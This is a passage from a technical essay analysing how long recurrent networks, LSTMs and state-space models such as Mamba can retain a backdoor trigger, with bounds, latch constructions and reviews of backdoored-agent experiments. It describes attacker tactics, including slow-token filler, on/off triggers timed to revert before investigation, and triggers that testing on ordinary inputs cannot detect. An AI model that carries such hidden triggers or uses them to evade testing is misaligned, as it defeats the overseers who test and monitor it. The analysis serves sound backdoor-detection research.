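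$$\Delta \le G\,S\,\rho^{\tau}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad H(\varepsilon) \le \frac{\ln(GS/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/\rho)} .$$

A network of 1,000 tanh units, $h_t = \tanh(Wh_{t-1} + Ux_t)$, is a contraction if the matrix $W$ can't stretch any vector by more than a factor $\rho < 1$. This is because tanh never increases the distance between two numbers. Every unit stays between $-1$ and $1$, so $S$ is at most $2\sqrt{1000}$, or about 63. With $\rho = 0.9$, $G = 1$ and a required gap of 0.01, the horizon is at most 83 steps.

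Multiplying the readout gain by 1,000 adds only 66 steps to the bound, because the gain is inside the logarithm. Quadrupling the number of units adds about 7. Raising $\rho$ to 0.99 takes the bound from 83 steps to about 870. An attacker who wants a distant trigger would therefore do far better to slow the forgetting than to increase the readout gain.

This weak effect of gain depends on exponential forgetting. Hanson and Raginsky also allow systems whose states converge more slowly, for example as $\tau^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ greater than 1. If the gap is at most $GS\tau^{-\alpha}$, the bound on the horizon becomes $(GS/\varepsilon)^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 2$, multiplying the gain by a million multiplies this bound by a thousand.

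Hammer and Tiňo also show the converse, that any definite memory machine, however long its window, can be simulated by a contractive network. So there is no single limit on how far back all contractive networks can remember. A contractive network can retain a distinction from 10,000 steps ago if its contraction factor $\rho$ is close to 1 or its readout has enough gain. With $\rho = 0.9$, the gain would have to exceed $10^{450}$, far beyond the range of ordinary computer arithmetic.

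The update doesn't have to shrink every difference at every step. For example, suppose the state holds two numbers, $p_t = 0.5\,p_{t-1} + 10\,q_{t-1}$ and $q_t = 0.5\,q_{t-1} + x_t$. A difference of 1 in $q$ becomes a difference of 10 in $p$ one step later, so the distance between states grows at first. The difference then decays, falling below 0.01 by the fifteenth step. Hanson and Raginsky cover such cases with the Demidovich criterion, which requires the distance to shrink only when measured in suitable coordinates. The bound has the same form as before, with additional constants inside the logarithm.

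### Do trained networks forget this way?

People usually initialize recurrent networks with small weights, so many start out as contractions, but training can change that. Tiňo and colleagues describe experiments that compared trained networks with predictors built from untrained ones. On a series of laser measurements, for which a finite window works well, training helped only slightly. On an artificial language with deeply nested structures, which no finite window can capture, the trained networks did much better.

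Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, studied what happens when training must keep the network a contraction. They asked when a network with a limited window could replace a recurrent one, and their formula for the window's length is also logarithmic in the gain. On four tasks, all the networks they trained without constraints violated the contraction condition. They then retrained them, adjusting the weights after every update so that the condition held.

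This constraint barely affected the performance of simple recurrent networks. When they predicted the next word of Wikipedia text, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 146.7 to 143.5. For LSTMs, which add gates that control what the state keeps, it rose from 95.7 to 113.2. On the two tasks that didn't involve predicting text, the constrained LSTMs did about as well as the unconstrained ones. Miller and Hardt point out that their condition for LSTMs is stricter than necessary, so a weaker one might hurt performance less.

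Some recurrent networks are designed to forget. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) restricts a network so that any two of its internal trajectories converge exponentially under the same observations, at a rate set by a parameter. The aim is to erase the effect of an arbitrary starting guess. In such a network the first premise holds by design, as long as the observations stay within the range the proof covers.

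### When a tiny gap is enough

The third premise is that the behaviour needs a gap of at least $\varepsilon$. That is reasonable for a probability or the angle of a steering wheel, but many systems turn a number into a decision. If an alarm goes off whenever a score exceeds a threshold, a change of a billionth in the score can set it off.

A threshold can even remove the limit. If the filter has $a = 0.9$, every input except the trigger is zero, and the alarm goes off whenever $h_t > 0$, then in exact arithmetic the alarm goes off however long ago the trigger appeared, even though the state is only about $10^{-46}$ after 1,000 steps. The filter has fading memory, but the filter and threshold together don't, because a threshold isn't continuous. We can think of the threshold as a readout with infinite gain, which makes the contraction bound infinite too.

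Likewise, a language model that always outputs its highest-scoring token can switch tokens because of an arbitrarily small change if the top two scores are nearly tied.

But the rest of the input has to produce the near-tie. A gap of size $\Delta$ can change the decision only if the clean score is within $\Delta$ of the threshold. If clean scores are spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$ and the threshold is 0, a gap of 0.01 can change at most one decision in a hundred, and a gap of $10^{-46}$ will practically never change one. An attacker who controls only the trigger can therefore rarely exploit the threshold at long distances. An attacker who also controls the text after the trigger may be able to hold the score near the threshold, and the horizon as defined here allows for that worst case.

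We can recover a finite bound if every score, triggered or clean, stays at least a known distance from the threshold. If that distance is 0.1, the score must change by at least 0.2 to change the decision, so we can use 0.2 as $\varepsilon$. For a model that picks the top token, the corresponding condition is a minimum lead of the first token over the second. Ordinary language models don't guarantee such a lead, because text often has several plausible continuations.

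### What rounding does

Computers store each number in the state with limited precision, so once two states round to the same values, no readout can distinguish them. If they then receive the same inputs and the computation is deterministic, they stay identical.

Just above 1, neighbouring numbers are about $10^{-7}$ apart in single precision, a standard 32-bit format, and about 0.008 apart in bfloat16, a shorter format common in neural networks. If the state of the $a = 0.9$ filter is around 1, the trigger's effect shrinks to the size of this spacing after roughly 150 steps in single precision and 46 in bfloat16. Extra gain in the readout then helps little, because almost none of the trigger's effect is left to amplify.

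The floor is lower when the state is close to zero, because the numbers these formats can represent are closer together there. If every other input is zero, the effect of the same trigger stays above the smallest normal single-precision number, about $10^{-38}$, for more than 800 steps.

Rounding can also preserve a trigger. Suppose the filter rounds its state to the nearest 0.01 after every step. A trigger of 1 decays to 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on, until the state reaches 0.04. The next value, 0.036, rounds back to 0.04, so the state stays there. (If ties round upwards, it stays at 0.05 instead.) In exact arithmetic, the gap would fall below 0.01 after 44 steps, but with rounding it never does. The rounded update is no longer a contraction, so the first premise is false for the filter as the computer runs it.

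Varied input usually removes a remnant like this. When two states are one rounding step apart, the filter brings them to 0.9 of a rounding step apart before rounding. If their position relative to the rounding grid is effectively random, they have about one chance in ten of rounding to the same value at each time step. Long stretches of constant input are more dangerous, because the same rounding can repeat indefinitely. A proof that a deployed model forgets therefore has to account for rounding, or at least be accompanied by tests for differences that stop shrinking.

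### Triggers outside the tested inputs

The second premise is the easiest to get wrong, because tests on ordinary text usually leave the trigger out. Miller and Hardt's LSTM language models show how much the input set can matter. The models failed the general condition, which covers every possible input, but with only inputs from the data, they found that the update contracted over blocks of about 80 steps for the character model and about 100 for the word model. They also cite an earlier experiment in which LSTM states converged after about 70 steps, but only on sequences from the data.

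In the derivation for contractions, the trigger only sets the starting distance between the two states, which then shrinks during the text that follows. So the bound still holds however strange the trigger is, provided that ordinary text afterwards brings *every* pair of states together, including states that ordinary text never produces. Evidence about the states reached in normal use isn't enough, as shown by the tanh network from the previous section, which one large pulse can switch permanently.

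Miller and Hardt's test partly addresses this. They took the inputs from the data, but they searched for the pair of states that contracted least, using gradient ascent, which improves a guess in small steps. If the search found that pair, the result would also apply to states left by an unfamiliar trigger. However, gradient ascent can miss that pair, and they tested ordinary models in which nobody had deliberately hidden a trigger.

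A finite vocabulary allows a stronger guarantee. Tiňo and colleagues assign each symbol its own contraction factor and use the largest, $\rho_{\max}$, in the bound. If every token in the vocabulary has a factor below 1 for all pairs of states, the bound covers every string, including those that contain a trigger.

That bound may be much longer than the horizon in ordinary text, because the total shrinkage is the product of the factors for the tokens after the trigger. Suppose nearly all tokens have a factor of 0.9 but one has a factor of 0.999. If the states start 1 apart and the readout has a gain of 1, the gap falls below 0.01 after about 44 steps of ordinary text, but it might take about 4,600 steps if the text contains only the slow token. An attacker who can choose what comes after the trigger would use the slow token as filler.

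## Recurrent networks that hold a trigger indefinitely

A network escapes the contraction bound if two of its states can stay apart while they receive the same inputs. One unit is enough for this. Take the small network that served earlier as an example of fading memory on small inputs,

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + u_t),$$

and start it in its negative state. In a language model, $u_t$ would be a number that other parts of the network compute from the current token.

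Its two stable resting values are about $+0.957$ and $-0.957$. It can also rest at 0, but that point is unstable because each step roughly doubles any small deviation.

To see which inputs can dislodge the state from $-0.957$, suppose the same positive input $u$ arrives at every step. It moves the lower resting value upwards, and at some size of $u$ that resting value disappears. This happens when the curve $\tanh(2h+u)$ has a slope of exactly 1 where it meets the line $h$, so $2(1-h^2) = 1$ and $h = -1/\sqrt{2}$. The corresponding input is

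$$u^* = \sqrt{2} - \operatorname{artanh}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.533.$$

Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi analysed this kind of unit in their 1994 paper *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*. Grimes and Erkan, in slides on the paper with the same title, call $u^*$ the escape threshold. No sequence of inputs below it, however long, can push the state out. Because tanh is increasing, the state is highest when every input is the largest allowed, and even then it settles at a negative value. If ordinary inputs lie between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, the state stays between $-0.986$ and $-0.802$ indefinitely.

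A trigger consisting of a single input of $+3$ takes the state from $-0.957$ to $0.795$, and ordinary inputs can't bring it back. Even in the worst case, where the state is at $-0.986$ when the trigger arrives and every later input is $-0.5$, the state never drops below 0.77 afterward. The output gap therefore stays above 1.5 at every distance, and the horizon for any gap up to that size is infinite. This unit is a *latch*, a part of the state that keeps its new value after a brief input switches it.

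An input of $-3$ would switch it back. The state therefore lasts only until the opposite signal arrives, and an attacker could send that signal deliberately. Yang and colleagues, who built the backdoored grid-world agent, suggest pairing an "on" trigger with an "off" trigger so that the agent returns to normal before anybody investigates.

The trigger can also be a series of smaller inputs. A single input of 0.6 has no lasting effect on the latch, but twelve in a row move the state from $-0.957$ past zero.

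### What tests on ordinary inputs measure

Suppose a tester runs this latch on ordinary inputs only. Changing one input from 0 to 0.5 moves the state by 0.069. If the later inputs are zero, the difference falls below a millionth within seven steps. Each step shrinks the distance between any two states that ordinary inputs can produce to at most 71 per cent of what it was, so the tester can correctly prove that, with ordinary inputs, an output gap of 0.01 lasts at most eight steps.

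Now compare a second network, which cuts every input down to the range from $-0.5$ to $0.5$ before using it:

$$h_t = \tanh\bigl(2h_{t-1} + \text{clip}(u_t)\bigr).$$

When the two networks start in the same state, they give exactly the same outputs on every ordinary input, so no test on ordinary inputs can distinguish them. Yet the first has an infinite horizon, while the second has a horizon of at most eight steps for *all* inputs, including the trigger. Observing that a network forgets ordinary inputs is therefore no evidence about whether it forgets inputs outside that range.

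Someone who can read the weights has an advantage, because they can see immediately from the weight of 2 on the previous state that the unit has two stable resting values. In a network with thousands of interacting units, though, the bit may be spread over many of them, and there may be no single weight that reveals it.

### How an LSTM keeps a bit

The LSTM, or long short-term memory network, has explicit machinery for holding on to information. Each unit has a cell value $c_t$, which it updates by

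$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t).$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old value is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde c_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much the rest of the network receives. All three lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes them at every step from the current input and its previous output $h_{t-1}$. The candidate is computed from the same two sources and lies between $-1$ and $1$.

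To store a trigger, a unit can open its input gate when the trigger arrives, then keep the input gate near 0 and the forget gate near 1. If the forget gate has a constant value $f$ and nothing else enters, the stored value halves every

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/f)}$$

steps. Each gate is the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ of a weighted sum $z$, so the network can move $f$ towards 1 by making $z$ larger.

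| Forget gate $f$ | Weighted sum $z$ | Half-life in steps | Fraction left after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 7 | $10^{-458}$ |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 69 | $2 \times 10^{-44}$ |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 693 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 6,931 | 0.37 |

Adding 2.3 to $z$ makes the half-life about ten times as long. In exact arithmetic the gate never reaches 1, so a value stored this way always leaks, like the slow linear filters in the previous section. On a computer, though, the gate rounds to exactly 1 once $z$ exceeds about 17.3 in single precision or about 6.2 in bfloat16. The largest bfloat16 number below 1 is about 0.996, which gives a half-life of 177 steps. So if the hardware stores a constant gate in that format, the stored value either halves within 177 steps or doesn't leak at all.

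The input gate also matters. If the forget gate is exactly 1 but the input gate is 0.001 instead of 0, a thousand candidate values near $-1$ will reduce a stored value of 1 to about 0. A cell that only holds its value cannot correct this drift.

An LSTM can also hold a bit with the forget gate fully shut. Set $f_t = 0$ and $i_t = o_t = 1$, and let the candidate be $\tanh(3h_{t-1} + u_t)$. Then

$$h_t = \tanh\bigl(\tanh(3h_{t-1} + u_t)\bigr),$$

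which has stable resting values at about $+0.75$ and $-0.75$. The cell discards its old value at every step and rebuilds it from the previous output, correcting small errors as it does so. Measuring the forget gates alone would suggest that this network has no memory at all.

Some designers want recurrent networks to hold information indefinitely. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) proposes a recurrent unit modelled on neurons that can switch between two stable outputs, so each unit can hold its state without help from the rest of the network.

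In theory, there are also few limits on what such a memory can record. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) studies what recurrent networks compute as their weights grow very large and every unit and gate becomes all-or-nothing. In that limit, simple recurrent networks and GRUs, a relative of the LSTM with fewer gates, can do whatever a finite-state machine can do. One of Merrill's examples is a tiny network that accepts a string of bits if it contains a 1, so it can detect a trigger and hold it indefinitely. A finite-state machine can also respond only when several triggers appear in a set order. LSTMs can do more than finite-state machines because their cells can count.

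### The grid-world agent

The earliest experiment on a one-step trigger with a lasting effect is the grid-world study by Yang and colleagues. They trained an agent with two LSTM layers, of 64 and 32 units, on 17 by 17 grids with 30 holes. On such grids without the trigger, the agent reached the correct corner in 93.4 per cent of trials, compared with 94.8 per cent for an agent without a backdoor. They then tried other kinds of grid, with 1,000 trials for each. The table shows some of the results, as the percentage of trials that ended in the corner the agent should have gone to.

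| Grid | Holes | Clean agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 92.8 | 94.6 | 54.9 |
| 11 × 11 | 22 | 85.6 | 93.9 | 70.1 |
| 19 × 19 | 38 | 95.2 | 93.7 | 92.3 |
| 23 × 23 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 27 × 27 | 27 | 99.8 | 79.5 | 99.6 |

The backdoor worked worst on the smallest grid. Yang and colleagues suspect that, because episodes there are so short, the trigger came before the agent's internal values had settled. If so, a latch needs time to reach its resting state before a trigger can switch it reliably.

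To find where the backdoored agent stored its record of the trigger, the researchers ran both agents 350 times with the trigger and 350 without, on 27 by 27 grids with 90 to 100 holes. The trigger always appeared at step 12. These runs revealed the lasting shifts, described earlier, in a few of the backdoored agent's cells.

The shifts alone are only a correlation. Overwriting those values switched the agent's destination in both directions, which is more convincing evidence, and Yang and colleagues saw something similar in other backdoored agents. They conjecture that an LSTM keeps such long-term information in very few cells, which matters for monitoring. They expect clean agents to sometimes need lasting shifts too, for example to make a long detour, so a shifted cell wouldn't prove there is a backdoor.

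The 0 in the table comes from tests on an empty 23 by 23 grid, where the backdoored agent went to the attacker's corner every time even though no trigger had appeared. The grid had no randomly placed holes, so all 1,000 trials followed the same path and count as one failure. The cells that normally recorded the trigger had moved out of their usual range sometime between steps 23 and 30. In another run, the trigger did appear, but the value of a cell recording it dropped suddenly at step 20, and the agent didn't end up in the attacker's corner.

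Yang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be an input gate that opened wide or a forget gate that closed. The one-unit latch shows how a run of unremarkable inputs could cause a false alarm, since twelve inputs of 0.6 switch it and one does not. An attacker can't easily avoid this, because raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but also makes the latch miss more real triggers. Yang and colleagues saw signs of the same trade-off in their agents.

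The agent only had to remember the trigger for a few dozen steps. A cell with a constant forget gate of 0.99 would still hold 74 per cent of its value after 30 steps, and in a plot of that length its slow decay would look like a lasting shift. The experiment therefore can't show whether the agent could hold the trigger indefinitely or was slowly forgetting it.

### Longer delays

Later attacks on recurrent agents didn't test much longer delays. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) put a backdoor into LSTM agents that compete in simulated races and wrestling matches. The trigger was a brief behaviour by the opponent, after which the agent was supposed to lose. The agent's win rate fell by 17 to 37 percentage points, depending on the game. The researchers assumed an LSTM's memory fades gradually and lasts hundreds of steps at most, so they trained the agent to lose quickly, before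 it forgot the trigger. Most matches lasted 60 or 70 steps, and the researchers didn't measure how long the memory would have lasted.

Yu and colleagues used a pattern across several observations as the trigger, and limited both the pattern and its effect to ten steps. They explain that longer memories need more complex units and more training. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studies a team of agents, many of which use recurrent networks to make up for what they can't see. Its example trigger takes five steps, and the harmful behaviour lasts for a set period afterwards. The example sequential trigger in *BehaviorGuard* (2026) takes four steps.

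All these choices reflect how hard it is to train a long memory. Grimes and Erkan explain the difficulty by dividing the network into a detector, which recognizes the important input, and a latch, which stores the result. Until the latch works, the detector's early output has no effect on the final answer, so training can't improve the detector. Once the latch works, it wipes out small changes in the detector's output, so the training signal vanishes again. In the 1994 experiments, training succeeded less often as the sequences got longer.

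A recurrent network trained only on short sequences can still remember over long ones. The best evidence comes from work unrelated to attacks. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) trained simple tanh networks of 20 units to recognize strings that start with *b* and end with *a*, which is the first-symbol test with an easy extra condition. No training string was longer than 100 characters, and the training signal went back only 25 steps. They then tested 20 such networks on strings of a million characters, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent throughout.

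Random noise inside the units during training made the difference. A tanh unit near the middle of its range passes noise on, while one close to $-1$ or $+1$ hardly reacts to it, so training pushed the active units to the extremes. The states ended up in a few tight clusters, and each input symbol moved the network from one cluster to another. In networks trained on two other tasks, Oliva and Lago-Fernández knocked the state out of its cluster and found that it returned within a few steps. If the network corrects its errors that quickly, they don't build up, and it can run for a million steps as reliably as for a hundred.

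Oliva and Lago-Fernández also tested a standard LSTM, trained without the noise. It began to fail after about 300,000 characters on another task, and much earlier on the first-symbol task. They didn't look for the cause, but it could be drift in cells that hold their values without correcting them. Even so, these distances are hundreds or thousands of times longer than any in the attack experiments.

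### Noise on every unit

There is a serious theoretical objection to calling any of these memories permanent. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that no recurrent network with Gaussian noise on every unit can pass the first-symbol test at all lengths. Their network updates by

$$h_t = \sigma(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b + V_t),$$

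where $\sigma$ is a squashing function such as tanh and $V_t$ is a fresh random draw for every unit at every step. They don't require perfect answers. The network passes if, for some fixed margin, its probability of answering yes is always above one half by at least that margin when the answer is yes, and below one half by at least that margin when it is no. Choosing the size of the network, its weights or even the strength of the noise doesn't help.

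The proof uses a condition due to the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so from any state there is some chance of landing in any given region at the next step. Maass and Sontag show that there is a constant $c > 0$ and a fixed probability distribution $\rho$ such that

$$\Pr(h_t \in A \mid h_{t-1}, x_t) \;\ge\; c\,\rho(A)$$

for every set of states $A$, every previous state and every input. We can picture this as a lottery. At each step, with probability $c$, chance picks the next state from $\rho$ without regard to the current state, and everything the network had stored is gone.

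After $\tau$ steps, the probability that no such draw has occurred is $(1-c)^\tau$. Only in that case can it matter whether the trigger was in the input. If we take the output gap to be the difference in the probability of the hidden behaviour, then

$$\Delta \le (1-c)^\tau, \qquad\text{so}\qquad H(\varepsilon) \le \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\ln\bigl(1/(1-c)\bigr)} .$$

With $c = 0.001$, for example, a gap of 0.8 can last at most 223 steps and a gap of 0.01 at most about 4,600.

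The formula resembles the one for contractions, but it has $1-c$ in place of the contraction factor and no readout gain. The gain matters in a noiseless contraction because a sensitive enough readout can recover a tiny remnant of the trigger. Here the two *probability distributions* over states have nearly merged, and no readout can separate them again.

Maass and Sontag also determine exactly which tasks remain possible. Let $U^*$ stand for all finite strings over the input alphabet. A noisy network can recognize a set of strings $L$ if and only if

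$$L = E_1 \cup U^* E_2$$

for two finite sets of strings $E_1$ and $E_2$. In words, a string belongs to $L$ if it is one of a finite list of exceptions or if it ends in one of a finite list of endings. Apart from the exceptions, only the last few symbols count, up to some fixed number. So a noisy network can tell whether a string ends in 0, or whether the trigger occurred in the last 100 symbols. It can't tell whether a string of unlimited length begins with 0, or whether the trigger has *ever* occurred.

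They show that these remaining tasks are possible by giving the network a delay line, a chain of units that passes on the last $d$ symbols one place at a time, and making all the weights large enough to drown out the noise. Siegelmann, Roitershtein and Ben-Hur, in *Noisy Neural Networks and Generalizations*, show that the result depends on a more general property, weak ergodicity, which means that after enough steps with the same input, any two starting distributions over states become nearly the same. The noise can be discrete or continuous and may depend on the state and the input.

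The objection has a large gap because the list of exceptions, $E_1$, can be any finite set. It can contain every string of up to a million symbols that begins with 0. So for any fixed maximum length, some noisy network passes the first-symbol test. The theorem rules out a *single* network that passes at all lengths. A real model reads only a finite amount of text, so it matters how small $c$ is.

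We can estimate how long the one-unit latch keeps its bit if we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 to its input. The state never exceeds 1 in size, so a single draw of four standard deviations with the opposite sign always carries it across zero. The chance of a crossing is therefore at least 3 in 100,000 at every step, and the first one comes within about 32,000 steps on average. Several smaller pushes in a row can also carry the state across zero, so the true average is lower.

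With the standard deviation reduced to 0.05 and no other input, the latch can't switch unless at least one draw exceeds the escape threshold of 0.533, which is more than ten standard deviations. The chance of that is below $10^{-26}$ per step and still below $10^{-17}$ over a billion steps. The theorem applies to both latches, but only the first would lose its stored state within any realistic length of input.

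Ordinary inputs use up part of this safety margin. If they can reach 0.5, only 0.033 is left for noise. Raising the latch's weight from 2 to 4 widens the margin by raising the escape threshold from 0.53 to about 2.15, but it also means the trigger has to be larger.

### Noise and digital hardware

Rounding errors on ordinary digital hardware have a maximum size, so Maass and Sontag's theorem does not cover them. By contrast, Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that for every task a finite-state machine can perform, including the first-symbol test, there is a recurrent network that performs it without error, as long as the noise at each step stays below some positive limit.

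In the latch, noise with a maximum size acts like a small extra input, so the state never switches if the ordinary input and the noise together never exceed the escape threshold. When ordinary inputs stay within 0.5, noise as large as 0.03 at every step never switches it. In bfloat16, with an accurate routine for tanh, the rounding errors in one update total less than 0.02, so the latch holds its bit indefinitely even in this coarse format.

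Maass and Orponen show that, under very general conditions, any amount of noise reduces a recurrent network to a finite-state machine. A noiseless network with unlimited precision could in principle do far more. But a backdoor that stores one bit needs only two states, so this restriction hardly affects an attacker.

A stronger version of the objection rests on hardware faults. A stray particle or a failing component occasionally flips a bit in memory, and the resulting error can be large. Maass and Sontag point out that Michael Rabin proved the corresponding theorem for finite machines in 1963: if every state can follow every other state with positive probability, whatever the input, then only recent symbols matter in the long run. A digital computer in which every bit has some chance of flipping at every step meets that condition, so strictly speaking its memory of a trigger is finite too.

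How long the latch holds the trigger depends on the fault rate. A fault in one of its less significant bits disturbs the state only slightly, and the next few steps correct it. Only a fault that carries the state past the unstable point near zero, such as a flipped sign, erases the record. If that happened once in $10^{12}$ steps, the trigger would typically survive for about that many steps. Analogue chips, which compute with physical voltages or currents, may have noise that is both large and constant, so the theorem could impose a horizon short enough to matter on them.

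## State-space models, which are built to forget

A latch has two resting values because its state feeds back through a squashing function. State-space models leave out this feedback. Their update is linear in the state, which lets a computer process a long training text in parallel, and each step multiplies the old state by a factor below one. Two states that receive the same inputs therefore always approach each other, so the layer can't have two resting values.

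### How S4 and Mamba update the state

S4, a state-space model from 2021, runs many leaky filters side by side. Each filter keeps one number, which it updates by

$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + \Delta\, b\, x_t, \qquad a = e^{-\lambda\Delta}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the input, $b$ sets how strongly it enters, $\lambda$ is a positive decay rate and $\Delta$ is a positive number called the step size. The layer's output is a weighted sum of the filters. Because $\lambda\Delta$ is positive, the decay factor $a$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. (S4 can also use complex numbers, in which case each value rotates as it shrinks.)

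All these values stay fixed after training, so S4 has fading memory for the same reason as the linear filters discussed earlier. It also treats every token alike, so a trigger and a comma stored in the same filter decay at the same rate.

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, removed this restriction by having the model compute the step size from the current token, along with the weights for writing to the state and reading from it. The decay factor becomes $a_t = e^{-\lambda\Delta_t}$. In the simplest case, with one number in the state and $\lambda = 1$, they show that the update is

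$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t, \qquad g_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}},$$

where $z_t$ is a weighted sum of the current input and $1 - g_t$ is the decay factor. A step size of 5 gives $g_t = 0.993$, so the new token overwrites nearly everything in the state. A step size of 0.00001 makes $g_t$ about 0.00001, so the state passes through almost unchanged and the model ignores the token. To hold a trigger, a channel needs a large step when the trigger arrives and tiny steps afterwards.

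The same gate controls keeping and writing, so a step that keeps 99 per cent of the old state can give the new token a weight of only 1 per cent. *Naju* (Lim and Yoon, 2026) treats this as a handicap for models that must add new facts while keeping old ones, and gives its own model separate gates. The shared gate is much less of a handicap for a trigger, because the model writes the trigger at one step and keeps it at others.

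After $\tau$ further tokens, the fraction of a stored value that remains is

$$\exp\bigl(-\lambda\,(\Delta_{s+1} + \Delta_{s+2} + \dots + \Delta_{s+\tau})\bigr).$$

How much of the trigger remains therefore depends on the total of the step sizes since it appeared. With $\lambda = 1$, only 1 per cent remains once that total reaches 4.6. A hundred thousand tokens with a step size of 0.00001 add up to 1 and leave 37 per cent, while one token with a step size of 5 erases nearly everything. *Sessa* (2026) calls an unbroken run of near-zero steps a "preserve corridor" and points out that Mamba needs one for any long-range memory.

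### The recency theorem

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved that selection doesn't remove the decay. They measure how much token $s$ matters to output $t$ by an influence score, the size of the derivative $\partial y_t/\partial x_s$. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is compact.
2. The decay factors, the step sizes and the functions that write to and read from the state vary smoothly with the input.
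3. Each number in the state has its own decay factor, strictly between 0 and 1.

If $a_{\max}$ is the largest decay factor at any step and in any channel, then

$$\left|\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s}\right| \le C\,e^{-\kappa(t-s)},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\kappa$ is proportional to $\ln(1/a_{\max})$. Influence falls exponentially with distance, and the slowest channel sets the rate. The result covers S4, Mamba and many related models.

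We can show without derivatives that a single layer is a contraction. The tokens after the trigger give the same decay factors in both histories, so each step multiplies the difference between the two states by at most $a_{\max}$. The horizon bound for contractions therefore applies to the layer.

A layer can retain information forever even if every factor is below one. If successive factors are $1-\tfrac14$, $1-\tfrac19$, $1-\tfrac1{16}$ and so on, their product never falls below one half. Lim and Yoon therefore assume, in their fading-memory theorem for Naju, that a single number below one bounds every factor. In Mamba, such a number exists when the inputs lie in a compact set, because the step size is a continuous, positive function of the input and so has a minimum above zero on that set.

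Stacking layers doesn't remove the limit either. Once the difference in the first layer has died away, the second layer receives nearly equal inputs in both cases, so its own difference dies away too. But stacking can make the horizon much longer. If a filter with $a = 0.999$ feeds a second one of the same kind, the gap takes about 14,000 steps to fall to 0.01 in the second, compared with 4,603 in the first. When Wang and colleagues trained Mamba models of different depths, deeper ones did better with contexts of 8,192 tokens, but only up to a point. Each layer also averages over the text, and after many layers the representations of different tokens became hard to tell apart.

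### A horizon of 460,000 tokens

The theorem says that $a_{\max}$ is below one but not how far below. With a factor of 0.99999 and a required gap of 0.01, the horizon is

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln(1/0.99999)} \approx 460{,}000 \text{ tokens},$$

which is longer than most novels. With a factor of 0.999999 it is 4.6 million. The limit exists in both cases, but few inputs are long enough to reach it.

Untrained Mamba models start well short of this. Gu and Dao draw the initial step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1 and use decay rates of 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the slowest channels begin with a factor of about 0.999 and a horizon of roughly 4,600 tokens. But as with the LSTM's forget gate, training only has to change the weights modestly to extend the horizon. Lowering $z_t$ by 4.6 increases it to 460,000 tokens.

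The best evidence that training can do this is Gu and Dao's experiment on induction heads, a task in which the model is given one token followed by another and must output the second when the first reappears. They trained a two-layer Mamba on sequences of 256 tokens, and its accuracy was still perfect at 1,048,576 tokens. A channel needs an average decay factor of at least 0.9999993 to keep even half of a stored value over that distance. The model has to detect one item, store it and ignore everything else, which is very close to what a backdoor requires.

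Results are much worse on other tasks. Lim and Yoon trained models on sequences of length 512 with several facts scattered through them, then asked for one of the facts in sequences of length 2,048. Mamba averaged 62 per cent correct over five training runs, but only 7 per cent in the worst run. Its successor, Mamba-2, scored 33 per cent, while xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, scored 100 per cent. Naju scored 99 per cent even though its factors are also strictly below one, so strict decay can't be the whole explanation.

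Rounding can remove the bound, just as it can stop the leak in an LSTM cell. In single precision, the decay factor becomes exactly 1 when $\lambda\Delta$ is below about $3\times10^{-8}$. This helps explain a theorem in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) about models whose decay factors are never negative. At finite precision, such models can handle exactly the "star-free" languages, for inputs of any length. These include the first-symbol test and the flip-flop, a kind of latch. The two results don't conflict, because the recency theorem assumes exact arithmetic and decay factors below one.

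### What the influence score misses

A trigger replaces a whole token, so an estimate of its effect based on a derivative can be badly wrong. Suppose a harmless token gives the gate $z = -10$, the trigger gives $z = +10$, and the value to be written is 1. The slope of the gate at the harmless token is about 0.000045, so by that estimate, raising $z$ by 20 should change the stored value by about 0.0009. The actual change is 0.9999, over a thousand times larger.

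In a single layer, this error affects only the initial size of the difference, because the later decay factors are the same after the trigger as after the harmless token. Even so, with a decay factor of 0.999, a difference that starts 1,100 times larger takes about 7,000 more steps to fade. In a stack of layers, the trigger can also change the rate of decay. The upper layers compute their step sizes from the output of the lower ones, so a trace of the trigger in a lower layer might keep an upper layer's step sizes close to zero. A derivative taken at the harmless token could miss this effect completely.

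If the theorem's bound holds at every point between the harmless token and the trigger, adding up the slopes along the way bounds the effect of replacing one with the other. Wang and colleagues also measured influence scores in Mamba models of several sizes and found exponential decay both before and during training. But those measurements apply only to the inputs they used, so they can't show how far a trigger's influence would reach.

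### Recency in experiments

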